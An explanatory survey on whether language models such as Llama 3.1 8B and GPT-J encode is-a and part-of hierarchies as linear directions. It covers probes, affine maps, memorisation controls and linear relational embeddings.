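# Whether language models encode is-a hierarchies as linear directions

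## What it means for a model to encode a hierarchy linearly

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The model represents each piece as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and anything it has learned about Cairo must pass through such vectors to affect a prediction. Cairo is in Egypt, which is in Northern Africa, which is in Africa. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear algebra alone, meaning dot products and matrix multiplications, is enough to read each step of this chain and thousands like it off the vectors in four open models.

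Whether a model encodes geography linearly is a narrower question than whether it can answer geography questions correctly. A model could name the right continent for every city and still encode the continent in a form that no dot product recovers. Linear encodings attract attention because a researcher can measure a category with a single dot product and perhaps change it by adding a single vector.

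### Is-a links and part-of links

A hierarchy links specific items to more general ones. In each link, the specific item is the child and the general one is the parent. An item's depth is the number of links between it and the top. "A dolphin is a mammal" expresses an is-a relation, in which linguists call the parent a hypernym and the child a hyponym. Is-a relations are transitive. Since every dolphin is a cetacean and every cetacean is a mammal, every dolphin is a mammal, and whatever is true of all mammals is true of dolphins.

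"Cairo is in Egypt" expresses a part-of relation, which differs from is-a because Cairo is not a kind or instance of Egypt. In a part-of relation, the child need not inherit the parent's properties. Egypt borders Libya, for example, but Cairo does not. Part-of is also not always transitive. A violinist's thumb is part of the violinist, and the violinist is part of the orchestra, but people don't count the thumb as part of the orchestra.

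Part-of links between places convert easily to is-a links. If "places in Egypt" replaces "Egypt", the link becomes is-a, because Cairo is a place in Egypt and every place in Egypt is a place in Africa. Both relations then amount to one set lying inside another. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) defines hierarchy this way. It represents each category by the set of vocabulary words that belong to it, and one category is below another if its set is a subset of the other's.

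This is a fair reason to study is-a and part-of together, though pooling them hides some differences. Sakata and colleagues use five domains: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. When they put the link into words, they write "is part of" for locations and "is a" for the other four. In their main prompt, they use neither phrase and ask only for the "parent concept". An average over the five domains therefore measures something like "the next category up", and only the location scores are evidence about part-of. Research topics are a doubtful fit for is-a, since information retrieval is more naturally a part of computer science than a kind of it.

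Most is-a trees in this literature come from WordNet, a database of English. WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that share one meaning, and links each synset to a more general one. It also records part-of links, but researchers mostly use the is-a tree. Park and colleagues treated each synset as a category and gave it all the words below it in the tree, so that "dog" belongs to both the mammal set and the animal set. They kept synsets with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also takes its test trees from WordNet. Lexicographers drew up the tree used in these studies, so a model that grouped words in some other sensible way would score badly against it.

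### Hidden states and unembedding vectors

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A short common name may be a single token, while "Babe Ruth" takes several. The models here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

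In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at "Babe" is the same whatever word follows it. The model has processed the whole name only at its last token, which is why researchers, including Sakata and colleagues, usually look there for information about an entity. The hidden state at that token also depends on the text before the name, so the same name after a different opening sentence produces a different hidden state.

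The other vectors that matter sit at the output. Each token in the vocabulary has one fixed unembedding vector, and the model scores a candidate next token by taking the dot product of that vector with the last hidden state. Park and colleagues write λ(x) for the last hidden state after text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y. The probability of y is then

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

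where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For two candidates y₁ and y₀ the denominators cancel, which gives

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

At this last step, the model's preference between "Egypt" and "Kenya" is a dot product with a fixed vector, provided each name is one token. The architecture guarantees this linearity, but guarantees nothing similar in the middle layers, whose vectors still have to pass through many nonlinear operations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the theorems about linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle ones, and that nobody has yet explained why. Unembedding vectors also exist only for single tokens, so a category such as "Northern Africa", which spans more than one, has no unembedding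 vector of its own.

### Four claims under one name

The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts as directions in their vector spaces. It goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Park and colleagues call the hypothesis informal, and Lee and colleagues show why this is a problem. The hypothesis is false if it covers all concepts, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no counterexample can refute it if it covers only some. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for claims about a named model, layer, concept and dataset, such as "A linear readout of layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B recovers the country for the cities on this list" rather than "Llama encodes geography linearly".

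"Linearly encoded" is used in four different ways for hierarchies, and small made-up vectors can show how they differ. The table gives the hidden states for eight cities in two imaginary models, where each hidden state has three numbers, x, y and z.

| City | Country | Continent | Separated layout | Crossed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | Egypt | Africa | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Alexandria | Egypt | Africa | (4, 2, −1) | (2, 2, −1) |
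| Nairobi | Kenya | Africa | (4, −2, 1) | (−2, −2, 1) |
| Mombasa | Kenya | Africa | (4, −2, −1) | (−2, −2, −1) |
| Tokyo | Japan | Asia | (−4, 2, 1) | (2, −2, 1) |
| Osaka | Japan | Asia | (−4, 2, −1) | (2, −2, −1) |
| Delhi | India | Asia | (−4, −2, 1) | (−2, 2, 1) |
| Mumbai | India | Asia | (−4, −2, −1) | (−2, 2, −1) |

**A linear classifier can recover the parent.** A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a label from hidden states. A linear probe computes a score w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a weight vector and b is a constant, and predicts the label from the score's sign. If there are several candidate parents, it computes a score for each and picks the highest. In the separated layout, a probe with w = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0 recovers the continent of every city.

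**One affine map sends every child to its parent.** An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. In the separated layout, the matrix that keeps x and y and erases z sends both Cairo and Alexandria to (4, 2, 0), which can serve as the vector for Egypt. It also sends the cities of each of the other three countries to a single point. This condition is stricter than having a linear classifier. If a model had one number per city, with African cities at 1 and 5 and Asian cities at −1 and −2, a threshold at zero would sort them perfectly. But an affine map that sends 1 and 5 to the same point has to multiply by zero, so it sends the Asian cities there as well. Conversely, if an affine map sends every child to its parent, picking the parent nearest to the map's output works as a linear classifier.

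In the separated layout, a single affine map can cover only one step of the hierarchy, such as the step from cities to countries. Each country's vector is the average of its cities' vectors, and affine maps preserve averages. A map that sends every Egyptian city to Egypt therefore also sends Egypt to itself, not to Africa. Going from countries to continents takes another map, and Sakata and colleagues fit a separate one for each depth.

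**A child's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement.** In the separated layout, Cairo is (4, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 1). The first vector represents Africa, the second picks out Egypt within Africa, and the third picks out Cairo within Egypt. Several recent formal statements of the hypothesis take this additive form. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write a hidden state as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the same equation and adds the condition that only a few features are active at once. For a hierarchy, the refinement must be restricted in some way, because otherwise the claim is true of any vectors, since any child's vector equals its parent's vector plus the difference between them. Park and colleagues' theory requires the refinement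 to be at a right angle to the parent's vector.

The vector that a model adds for a category can differ from the vector that reads the category out. Suppose a model represents each city with two numbers, adding (1, 0) for "African" and (1, 1) for "coastal". Alexandria is both, so its state is (2, 1). The probe that reads "African" correctly for every city is (1, −1), because it has to ignore the coastal vector. Adding that probe vector to Alexandria's state to make it more African also makes it less coastal. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that the two vectors differ in general because they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If the first coordinate of every state doubles, the first coordinate of an added vector also doubles, but the first coordinate of a probe halves.

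Garg and colleagues also show that if k features are active at a time, the number of dimensions a model needs grows in proportion to k when the decoder can take any form, and almost in proportion to k² when it has to be linear. A model could therefore have enough dimensions to store its features additively but not enough to make all of them linearly readable.

**The model uses the direction when it predicts.** Suppose a model stores the continent twice, once in x and once in a fourth number, and its later layers don't use x. A probe on x would score perfectly, but editing x wouldn't change the output. Only an intervention can show which copy the model uses. Sakata and colleagues intervene by subtracting the direction for "part of France" from the hidden state for Paris, adding the one for "part of Germany", and checking whether Germany now outranks France.

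### When the continent is there but no plane finds it

The crossed layout contains the same facts as the separated one. No two cities share a vector, and the country is still linearly readable. The continent is also recoverable, since the product of x and y is 4 for every African city and −4 for every Asian one. But this product is not a linear function, and no linear probe can separate the two continents. The four African vectors sum to zero, as do the four Asian ones, so for any w and b the scores for each continent sum to 4b. A working probe would need one sum to be positive and the other not.

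A linear probe on the crossed layout still gets six of the eight cities right, by separating the Egyptian cities from the rest and labelling all the others Asian. A probe can therefore score 75% on a layout that has no direction for the continent. Lee and colleagues recount a similar result from a study of the board game Othello. Linear probes on a small model trained on game records told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", meaning the player to move and the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. A stone's colour depends on whose stone it is and which side is to move, combined in the same crossed way as x and y in the table.

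A failed linear probe, then, does not show that the information is missing. A more flexible probe might find it, but such a probe can also learn the mapping from country to continent itself. In the crossed layout the country is readable, so a probe with enough capacity could read the country and then look up the continent in a table it memorised during training. Its success would show only that the model encodes countries. This is the main argument for restricting the test to linear readouts, even though they miss some information.

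### Categories without a tree

Even if a linear readout succeeds at every level, that may be little evidence that the vectors encode the tree connecting the levels. In a flat layout, for example, Egypt is (1, 0, 0, 0), Kenya (0, 1, 0, 0), Japan (0, 0, 1, 0) and India (0, 0, 0, 1). The probe (1, 1, −1, −1) reads the continent perfectly, but the probe (1, −1, −1, 1) reads an invented continent of Egypt and India just as well. All four countries are equally far apart, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes the real grouping from the invented one. The continent probe also scores perfectly in the separated layout, but there Egypt lies 4 units from Kenya and 8 from Japan, so the distances reflect the tree.

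Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi make the same point with nonsense words in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* (2024). They take six tokens, the letters a to f, whose vectors are mutually perpendicular, and call the first three "bleggs" and the others "rubes". They also give each blegg its own subcategory. The sum of the vectors for a, b and c detects bleggs without error, although the grouping has no basis in language.

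Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the argument does not hold exactly for a whole vocabulary, but it does apply near the top of a hierarchy, where there are few items. The location data of Sakata and colleagues contain 263 countries and territories, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. Unless some of those 263 vectors are exact linear combinations of others, a linear probe can fit any division of them into continents, including an alphabetical one. A perfect score on the probe's training countries is therefore no evidence that the model encodes the hierarchy, and the probe must be tested on countries, or preferably whole branches of the tree, left out of its training.

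Even on new items, readouts can do well at each level and still give answers that are inconsistent with each other. For the Chinese city of Leping, the readouts of Sakata and colleagues gave India, then Eastern Asia, then Asia. Scoring each level separately gives credit for the two correct answers, Eastern Asia and Asia, even though India is not in Eastern Asia.

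## Linear maps between word vectors and the problem of memorised categories

Before today's language models existed, researchers fitted maps from child words to parent words using static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, trained such vectors on a Chinese online encyclopedia and tried to map the vector for "goldfish" to the vector for "fish".

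### One matrix per cluster

The simplest map adds the same vector to every child, as in the step from "king" to "queen". Fu and colleagues found that the step from "goldfish" to "fish" was close to the one from "prawn" to "shrimp", and the step from "carpenter" to "labourer" was close to the one from "clown" to "actor". But the fish step and the labourer step were quite different. A constant step can't be exactly right even within one category, because if adding the same vector to "goldfish" and "carp" gave "fish" both times, the two words would have the same vector.

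A matrix can do better because it can erase the differences between siblings. Fu and colleagues took about 15,000 child-parent pairs from a Chinese thesaurus and chose the matrix Φ that minimised the average of ‖Φx − y‖², where x is the child's vector and y the parent's. They judged a single matrix too crude for such a varied relation. The matrix has to erase the direction that separates goldfish from carp, but that direction may also help to separate labourers from actors, a distinction the matrix has to keep.

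They therefore sorted the pairs into clusters by their steps, y − x, and fitted a separate matrix to each cluster. To judge a new pair, they found the cluster whose typical step was closest to y − x and applied that cluster's matrix to x. They accepted the pair if the result was close enough to y. On a hand-labelled test set, 80.5% of the accepted pairs were correct, and the method found 68.0% of the correct pairs, for an F-score of 73.7%. Combining this method with an earlier one that extended a hand-built hierarchy raised the F-score to 80.3%.

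The clusters make the result harder to interpret. If each cluster contained only one parent, a map that returned that parent for every child would fit perfectly, and the collection of maps would amount to a list of known categories. The method also uses the candidate parent to choose the cluster.

### Memorising the parent

In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) tested classifiers that take two word vectors and decide whether the second word is a parent of the first. They concluded that the classifiers mostly learned which words make typical parents. If "animal" is the correct parent in most of the training pairs that contain it, a classifier can accept "animal" every time and ignore the first word. This became known as lexical memorisation.

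The invented data set below shows how well the shortcut can score. It has twelve pairs, with one true pair and one false pair in each row.

| Child | Correct parent | False candidate |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin | animal | tail |
| sparrow | animal | tail |
| truck | vehicle | wheel |
| tram | vehicle | wheel |
| violin | instrument | string |
| harp | instrument | string |

Suppose a classifier uses only the second word of each pair. It outputs yes if that word was a correct parent in training, no if it was a false candidate, and a guess if the word is new. After training on the dolphin, truck and violin rows, it classifies all six remaining pairs correctly, although "sparrow", "tram" and "harp" were not in its training data. A random split of a large data set gives much the same result, because most of the parents occur in both the training and test sets.

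If the training data are the four animal and vehicle rows and the test data are the two instrument rows, no word appears in both. A classifier using the shortcut can then only guess, so its expected score is 50%, while one that had learned the is-a relation itself would still do well. The shortcut also fails on mismatched pairs, since it accepts "a truck is an animal". Levy and colleagues built such pairs by giving each child another child's parent, and the classifiers accepted them nearly as often as true pairs.

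Some of these classifiers could not have learned to match the two words, whatever their training data. A linear classifier that receives the two vectors side by side computes the score w₁ · x + w₂ · y + b, in which no term depends on both words. Its scores for dolphin–animal and truck–vehicle therefore have the same sum as its scores for dolphin–vehicle and truck–animal. If it gives both true pairs a positive score, it also gives at least one false pair a positive score. Using the difference y − x as the input does not help, because the score still has a separate term for each word.

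This argument does not apply to the maps of Fu and colleagues, because the distance between Φx and y depends on both words. But a map can still memorise parents, and only a test with parents that were not in the training data can show whether it has.

The problem persists in recent data. The hypernymy data set in *RankAlign* (2025), a study of why models' answers disagree with their own judgements of those answers, has only 44 different parents. With 3,000 training items, each parent occurs about 68 times on average. *RankAlign* therefore added a split in which ten parents appear only in the test set, and another in which the training and test sets share no words. The second split has 2,676 training items and 419 test items, after the removal of roughly 900 of the original 4,000.

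Spelling variants can also leak between the training and test data. In a typical model's vocabulary, "dog" and "Dog" are separate tokens with separate unembedding vectors. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits probes for WordNet categories to these vectors in Pythia, a family of small open models. The paper's main split assigns each token independently, so "dog" may be in the training data and "Dog" in the test data. As a check, the paper repeats the test with all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

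Transitivity is another source of leakage in hierarchies. Lin and Ng (2022) reported that when their probe recognised two successive links, it also recognised the link that skips the middle term about 80% of the time. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, object that this probe's training data included both direct and indirect links. They argue that researchers should train the probe only on direct links when testing whether transitivity is present in the vectors.

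### Is-a links in BERT

In BERT, a model Google released in 2018, the vector for a word depends on the whole sentence. BERT learns by filling in blanks, so researchers can test it on sentences such as "A robin is a ___". On an existing set of 18 such sentences, BERT picked the right parent from nine options every time. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, extended the set to 576 sentences, and BERT's score fell to 67.5%. The score was 60.6% when they simply chose the parent whose static word2vec vector was closest to the child's, so BERT's advantage over much simpler vectors was small.

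Ravichander and colleagues then checked for consistency by putting each sentence into the plural. A model with general knowledge of robins should complete "robins are ___" as easily as "a robin is a ___". BERT got 44.1% of the plural sentences right, and 36.6% of the items right in both forms. For example, it chose "vehicle" for "a car" but "trees" for "cars". When the exact pattern "[child] is a [parent]" occurred in Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, it scored 78.3%. The researchers suspect that BERT was largely recalling phrases.

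A second experiment tested the vectors directly. A probe received BERT's vectors for two words, along with their difference and element-by-element product, and was trained to classify whether one word was a parent of the other. The probe had a hidden layer of 300 units, so it was not linear. To block the shortcut that Levy and colleagues had found, the researchers drew the false parents from the same broad group as the true ones. This worked, since a probe that received only the parent's vector scored about 48%, where guessing scores 50%.

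When the test children were new but their parents had appeared in training, the full probe scored 92.8%. When both were new, it scored 58.5%, almost the same as the 58.2% for static vectors. Blocking the shortcut was therefore not enough to make the probe learn a general relation. It seems to have learned to recognise the children of each parent it saw in training, which helps with a new bird but not with a new category.

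The 92.8% is still good evidence that BERT's vectors encode category membership, since the probe had to recognise new children. The 58.5% is weaker evidence that they lack a general is-a relation, because the pairs came from only nine parent categories, and holding some out left the probe very few examples of what parents have in common.

Later models do better under the stricter split. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put pairs of WordNet words into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a linear probe to classify each pair as one of four relations or "unrelated". No word occurred in both the training and test pairs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's best layer identified 75% of the pairs with the child first and 84% of those with the parent first. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the figures were 54% and 58%.

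These scores can't come from memorising words, but they don't establish whether the model encodes is-a relations as linear directions. The probe reads an average over the whole sentence, so the model may already have compared the two words. The probe might also rely on how general each word sounds, a property of single words that carries over to new ones.

### Random labels in thousands of dimensions

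The 263 countries and territories in the data of Sakata and colleagues are few enough for a linear probe to fit practically any grouping of them. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how the chance of such a fit falls as the number of examples grows. Take p points in N dimensions with no special alignment among them, and label each one yes or no by tossing a coin. The probability that some plane through the origin separates the two groups is

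2^(1−p) × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, N−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is also the probability of getting fewer than N heads in p − 1 tosses. It equals 1 when p is at most N, and exactly one half when p = 2N.

For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives a probability of about 98% that 8,000 randomly labelled points can be linearly separated, and about 1% for 8,400. A linear probe that perfectly separates 8,000 training examples could therefore almost certainly have done the same with meaningless labels.

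Scoring the probe on examples left out of its training removes this problem, because random labels have no pattern that carries over. *To See or To Please* (2026) illustrates this with three models that take both images and text. A probe trained to detect whether a model had received the image was at least 99% accurate in the best layers. When the probe was trained with random labels on 1,000 hidden states of the same kind, its accuracy on left-out examples averaged about 48%.

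But testing on left-out examples helps only if their words are also new to the probe. In many data sets the same word occurs in both training and test sentences, so a probe can memorise a label for the word and score well on sentences it was not trained on. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure this. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so the probe can only memorise the labels. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

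Hewitt and Liang tested the idea on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points, so even this probe memorised a great deal. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the vectors. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss on the real task.

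Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the reasoning behind control tasks. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe available to measure how much information the vectors contain, because a weaker one only underestimates the amount. They are right about measuring information, and they also show that, under mild assumptions, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. But the claim that a model encodes hierarchies linearly is about how easily a probe can extract the information, so restricting the probe to linear maps is part of the claim.

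A control task for hierarchies can't detect memorisation by giving words random labels if every test word is new, because the probe has never seen those words' labels and will score at chance however well it memorises. A more useful control shuffles links higher in the hierarchy, for example by assigning whole countries to invented continents. The researcher trains one probe on the real continents and another on the invented ones, then tests both on new cities in the same countries. If both do equally well, they may be identifying each city's country and mapping it to a memorised continent. Ruling that out requires testing on new cities in new countries.

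### Probes that detect the format

A probe can pass all these tests and still detect the wrong thing if some other property always accompanies the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that models represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. (Abductive reasoning means looking for the best explanation of some observations.) They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 250 tasks of each type. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy on tasks left out of its training.

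However, each type of task came from a different benchmark, with its own style and length, and the abductive tasks offered two answers where the others offered four. When the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that the probe had detected the format.

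The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because benchmark and reasoning type always went together. Removing one was bound to remove the other, even if the model did represent reasoning types. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may discard real signal. The experiment does show that 100% accuracy was no evidence for reasoning types, since a probe for the benchmark would have scored the same.

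Names can cause a similar confusion in a hierarchy. A probe might place Yokohama in Japan because of how Japanese names are spelled in English, even if the model has stored no geography. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on test questions, recommends comparing such results with two controls, random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. For cities, the second control would be a classifier that uses only the letters of the name.

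### What a convincing test needs

- The test set contains new children and new parents, with all spellings of a word on the same side. Holding out whole branches of the hierarchy, as Sakata and colleagues do, is stricter still.
- The false pairs include true children matched with other children's parents.
- Probes that see only the parent, or only the spelling and format of the input, score much worse than the full probe.
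- The probe does much better on the real categories than on random groupings of the same items.
- The result holds when the researcher rewords the input, for example from singular to plural.
- If the researcher edits hidden states, the fitted direction has more effect than random directions of the same length.

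## Linear maps computed from a model's own derivatives

A probe can memorise categories because researchers train it on labelled examples. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) built a linear map without training. When a model completes "Cairo is in the country of" with "Egypt", its layers turn a vector for Cairo into a prediction of Egypt. The researchers measured how this kind of computation responds to small changes in the subject's vector and built an affine map from these measurements. They called the map a linear relational embedding (LRE), a term Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2000 for an earlier way of representing relations as matrices.

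### From slopes to a map

Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Cairo" after one of the middle layers, and let o be the last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. The remaining layers compute o from s and the rest of the prompt, c, so we can write o = F(s, c). If c is fixed, o depends only on s. Nothing in the architecture makes F linear.

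Close to any given point, though, a smooth function is almost linear. For a function of one number, F(s) is roughly F(s₀) + F′(s₀)(s − s₀) when s is near s₀. For vectors, a matrix J, called the Jacobian, takes the place of the slope F′. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the jth number in o changes as the kth number in s changes. So, near s₀,

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀, c) − Js₀].

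The last expression is an affine map, with J as its matrix and the bracket as its constant. If s₀ is the state for Cairo, this map describes the model only near Cairo. It becomes interesting if it also works for Lima and Oslo, whose states may be far away. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged over eight subjects of the same relation:

W = average of Jᵢ, and b = average of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ].

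For each of the eight examples, the prompt also listed the other seven with their answers, so that the model would answer with a country rather than another plausible continuation. The results levelled off at about five examples.

The map needed one correction, because W was not steep enough. The cube root shows how this can happen. Suppose F(s) = ∛s, and the two known subjects lie at s = −1 and s = 1. F sends them to −1 and 1, but its slope at both points is only 1/3, because the curve is steep near zero and flattens out on either side. The recipe gives W = 1/3 and b = 0, so the map sends 1 to 1/3. Multiplying W by 3 corrects both outputs. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with about 6 billion parameters, Hernandez and colleagues compared the actual change in output between two subjects with the change that W predicts. In the four relations they report, the actual change was on average between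 2.5 and 4.3 times as large. They therefore defined the map as

LRE(s) = βWs + b,

with one value of β for each model, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rearrange the formula in a way that makes the role of β easier to see. In their version, which applies β to the constant as well,

LRE(s) = average of F(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

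Because the first average is the same for every city, the map gives much the same answer for all of them if the second term is too small. A larger β gives the individual city more weight.

If F were exactly affine, its Jacobian would be the same at every subject, and the map would need neither the averaging nor β. So an LRE that works only with β = 2.25 is evidence that a linear map can replace the model's computation and still produce the same answer, but not that the computation itself is linear.

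### What the derivatives add to a probe

Training adjusts a probe until its outputs match the labels, whereas computing W and b doesn't involve comparing the map's output with the right answer. The researchers tune a few settings, such as β and the layer that supplies s, but these are far too few to store a list of cities and countries.

An LRE also gets much more information from each example, because a single Jacobian describes how the output responds to a small change in any direction. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so W has almost 17 million entries. Eight pairs of cities and countries alone would specify W's output for only eight vectors and leave its effect in most other directions undetermined.

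The derivatives also reflect how the later layers use the hidden state. A probe can read information that no later layer uses, but the derivatives along the directions that encode it are zero, so it doesn't affect the LRE's output.

### How often the map agrees with the model

Hernandez and colleagues assembled more than 10,000 facts in 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 commonsense, 6 linguistic and 7 about stereotypes, such as the gender associated with an occupation. They tested each model only on the facts it got right, which for GPT-J left about half of the facts in the factual relations. This filter doesn't guarantee that the model knows those facts. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood, so it can answer correctly for his real children without knowing who they are.

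An LRE is faithful on an input if its output, passed through the model's final scoring step, gives the same top token in the whole vocabulary as the full model. Averaged over the relations, GPT-J's LREs were faithful 59% of the time with β = 2.25 and 43% with β = 1. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations.

The country-capital relation is a good test of memorisation. Every country in the data has a different capital, so none of the correct answers in the test appeared among the eight examples. A map that had only stored the examples' answers would have scored zero, but the LRE was faithful 88% of the time.

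By contrast, no method got above 6% for the relation between a company and its chief executive, although GPT-J named dozens of executives correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model cannot linearly encode so many possible names at a single layer. A later section covers the differences between relations.

They compared the LRE with four simpler maps, and it was the most faithful in each of the four groups of relations:

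- The identity baseline applies no map and decodes the subject's hidden state as if it were the final one.
- The translation baseline adds the same vector to every subject.
- The regression baseline fits a matrix to eight subject-object pairs.
- The embedding baseline applies an LRE to the subject's vector before the first layers have processed it.

The embedding baseline did poorly, which suggests that the early layers add the facts and that the map doesn't just extract them from the name. The comparison with regression is less informative because eight pairs are too few to determine a matrix of this size. It shows that derivatives make better use of a few examples, but regression on thousands of pairs might have done as well.

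Faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87% across four wordings of the question about capitals. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which trains a probe to match the model's output probabilities instead of using derivatives, also found that rewording made little difference. The LREs of Hernandez and colleagues worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name and didn't mention the relation.

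The choice of layer matters more. For the relation between athletes and their sports, faithfulness in GPT-J was high from layer 7 to layer 17 and then dropped sharply. One possible reason is that the later layers replace facts about the athlete with information about the next word, which is "plays" in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". When the researchers removed the words between the athlete and the sport, so that the sport came next, faithfulness no longer dropped sharply.

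An LRE can also recover a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The LRE, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of the 11,891 prompts and among the top three in 71%.

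### Scores for is-a and part-of relations

A few of the data set's relations link a child to a parent, although it was not designed to study hierarchies. The table gives their scores in GPT-J, along with results from a newer test by Rohweder and colleagues on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025. Causality is the success rate of an editing test, described below. The last row is for comparison.

| Relation | Type | Possible answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
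|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to its category | is-a | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Person to occupation | is-a | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Landmark to continent | part-of | 5 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| City to country | part-of | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Landmark to country | part-of | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Company to chief executive | neither | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The scores for OLMo are much higher, partly because the procedures differed. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best causality for each relation. For cities this was layer 2, where the model may not yet have added much information about the city. Rohweder and colleagues chose both the layer and β to give the best faithfulness on the same subjects they then scored, which inflates the scores. The city relation is also small, and GPT-J's score is based on only about 18 cities.

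The continent relation has only five possible answers, so a map that always gave the most common continent would score at least 20%. Rohweder and colleagues warn that with so few answers, an LRE can be faithful without using much information about the individual landmark. The country relations are harder because any set of eight cities leaves out at least 13 of the 21 countries, so the test includes countries that were not among the examples used to compute the map.

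Scoring only the first token can inflate the figures too. For the relation between people and their universities, OLMo output "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map counts as faithful in those cases if it outputs the same word. Rohweder and colleagues at first got a perfect score for birth years because both the model and the map were producing a blank space before the digits. The corrected score was 74%. Country names mostly avoid this problem, since all 91 countries in the landmark relation begin with different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary.

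A faithful map from cities to countries may still not represent the part-of relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained maps for 79 relations, instead of computing them from derivatives, and applied each map to the subjects of all the other relations. Maps often worked on other relations if the answers were of the same kind. For example, the relation between cities and countries shares a "country" property with the relation between personal names and birthplaces. These maps seem to retrieve a country associated with the subject, and being located in a country is only one such association.

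Rohweder and colleagues found similar evidence using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They split each LRE into the part that depends on the subject, βWs, and the constant. OLMo's LRE for capitals gave the right city for 12 of the 22 countries. It still got 12 right when they replaced its subject part with the one from the largest-city LRE, but none when they used the constant alone. So W can supply information about a country that is useful for more than one relation, while the constant helps select the answer. However, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that W alone did nearly as well as the full LRE for some relations, such as those between forms of the same word.

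### Inverting the map

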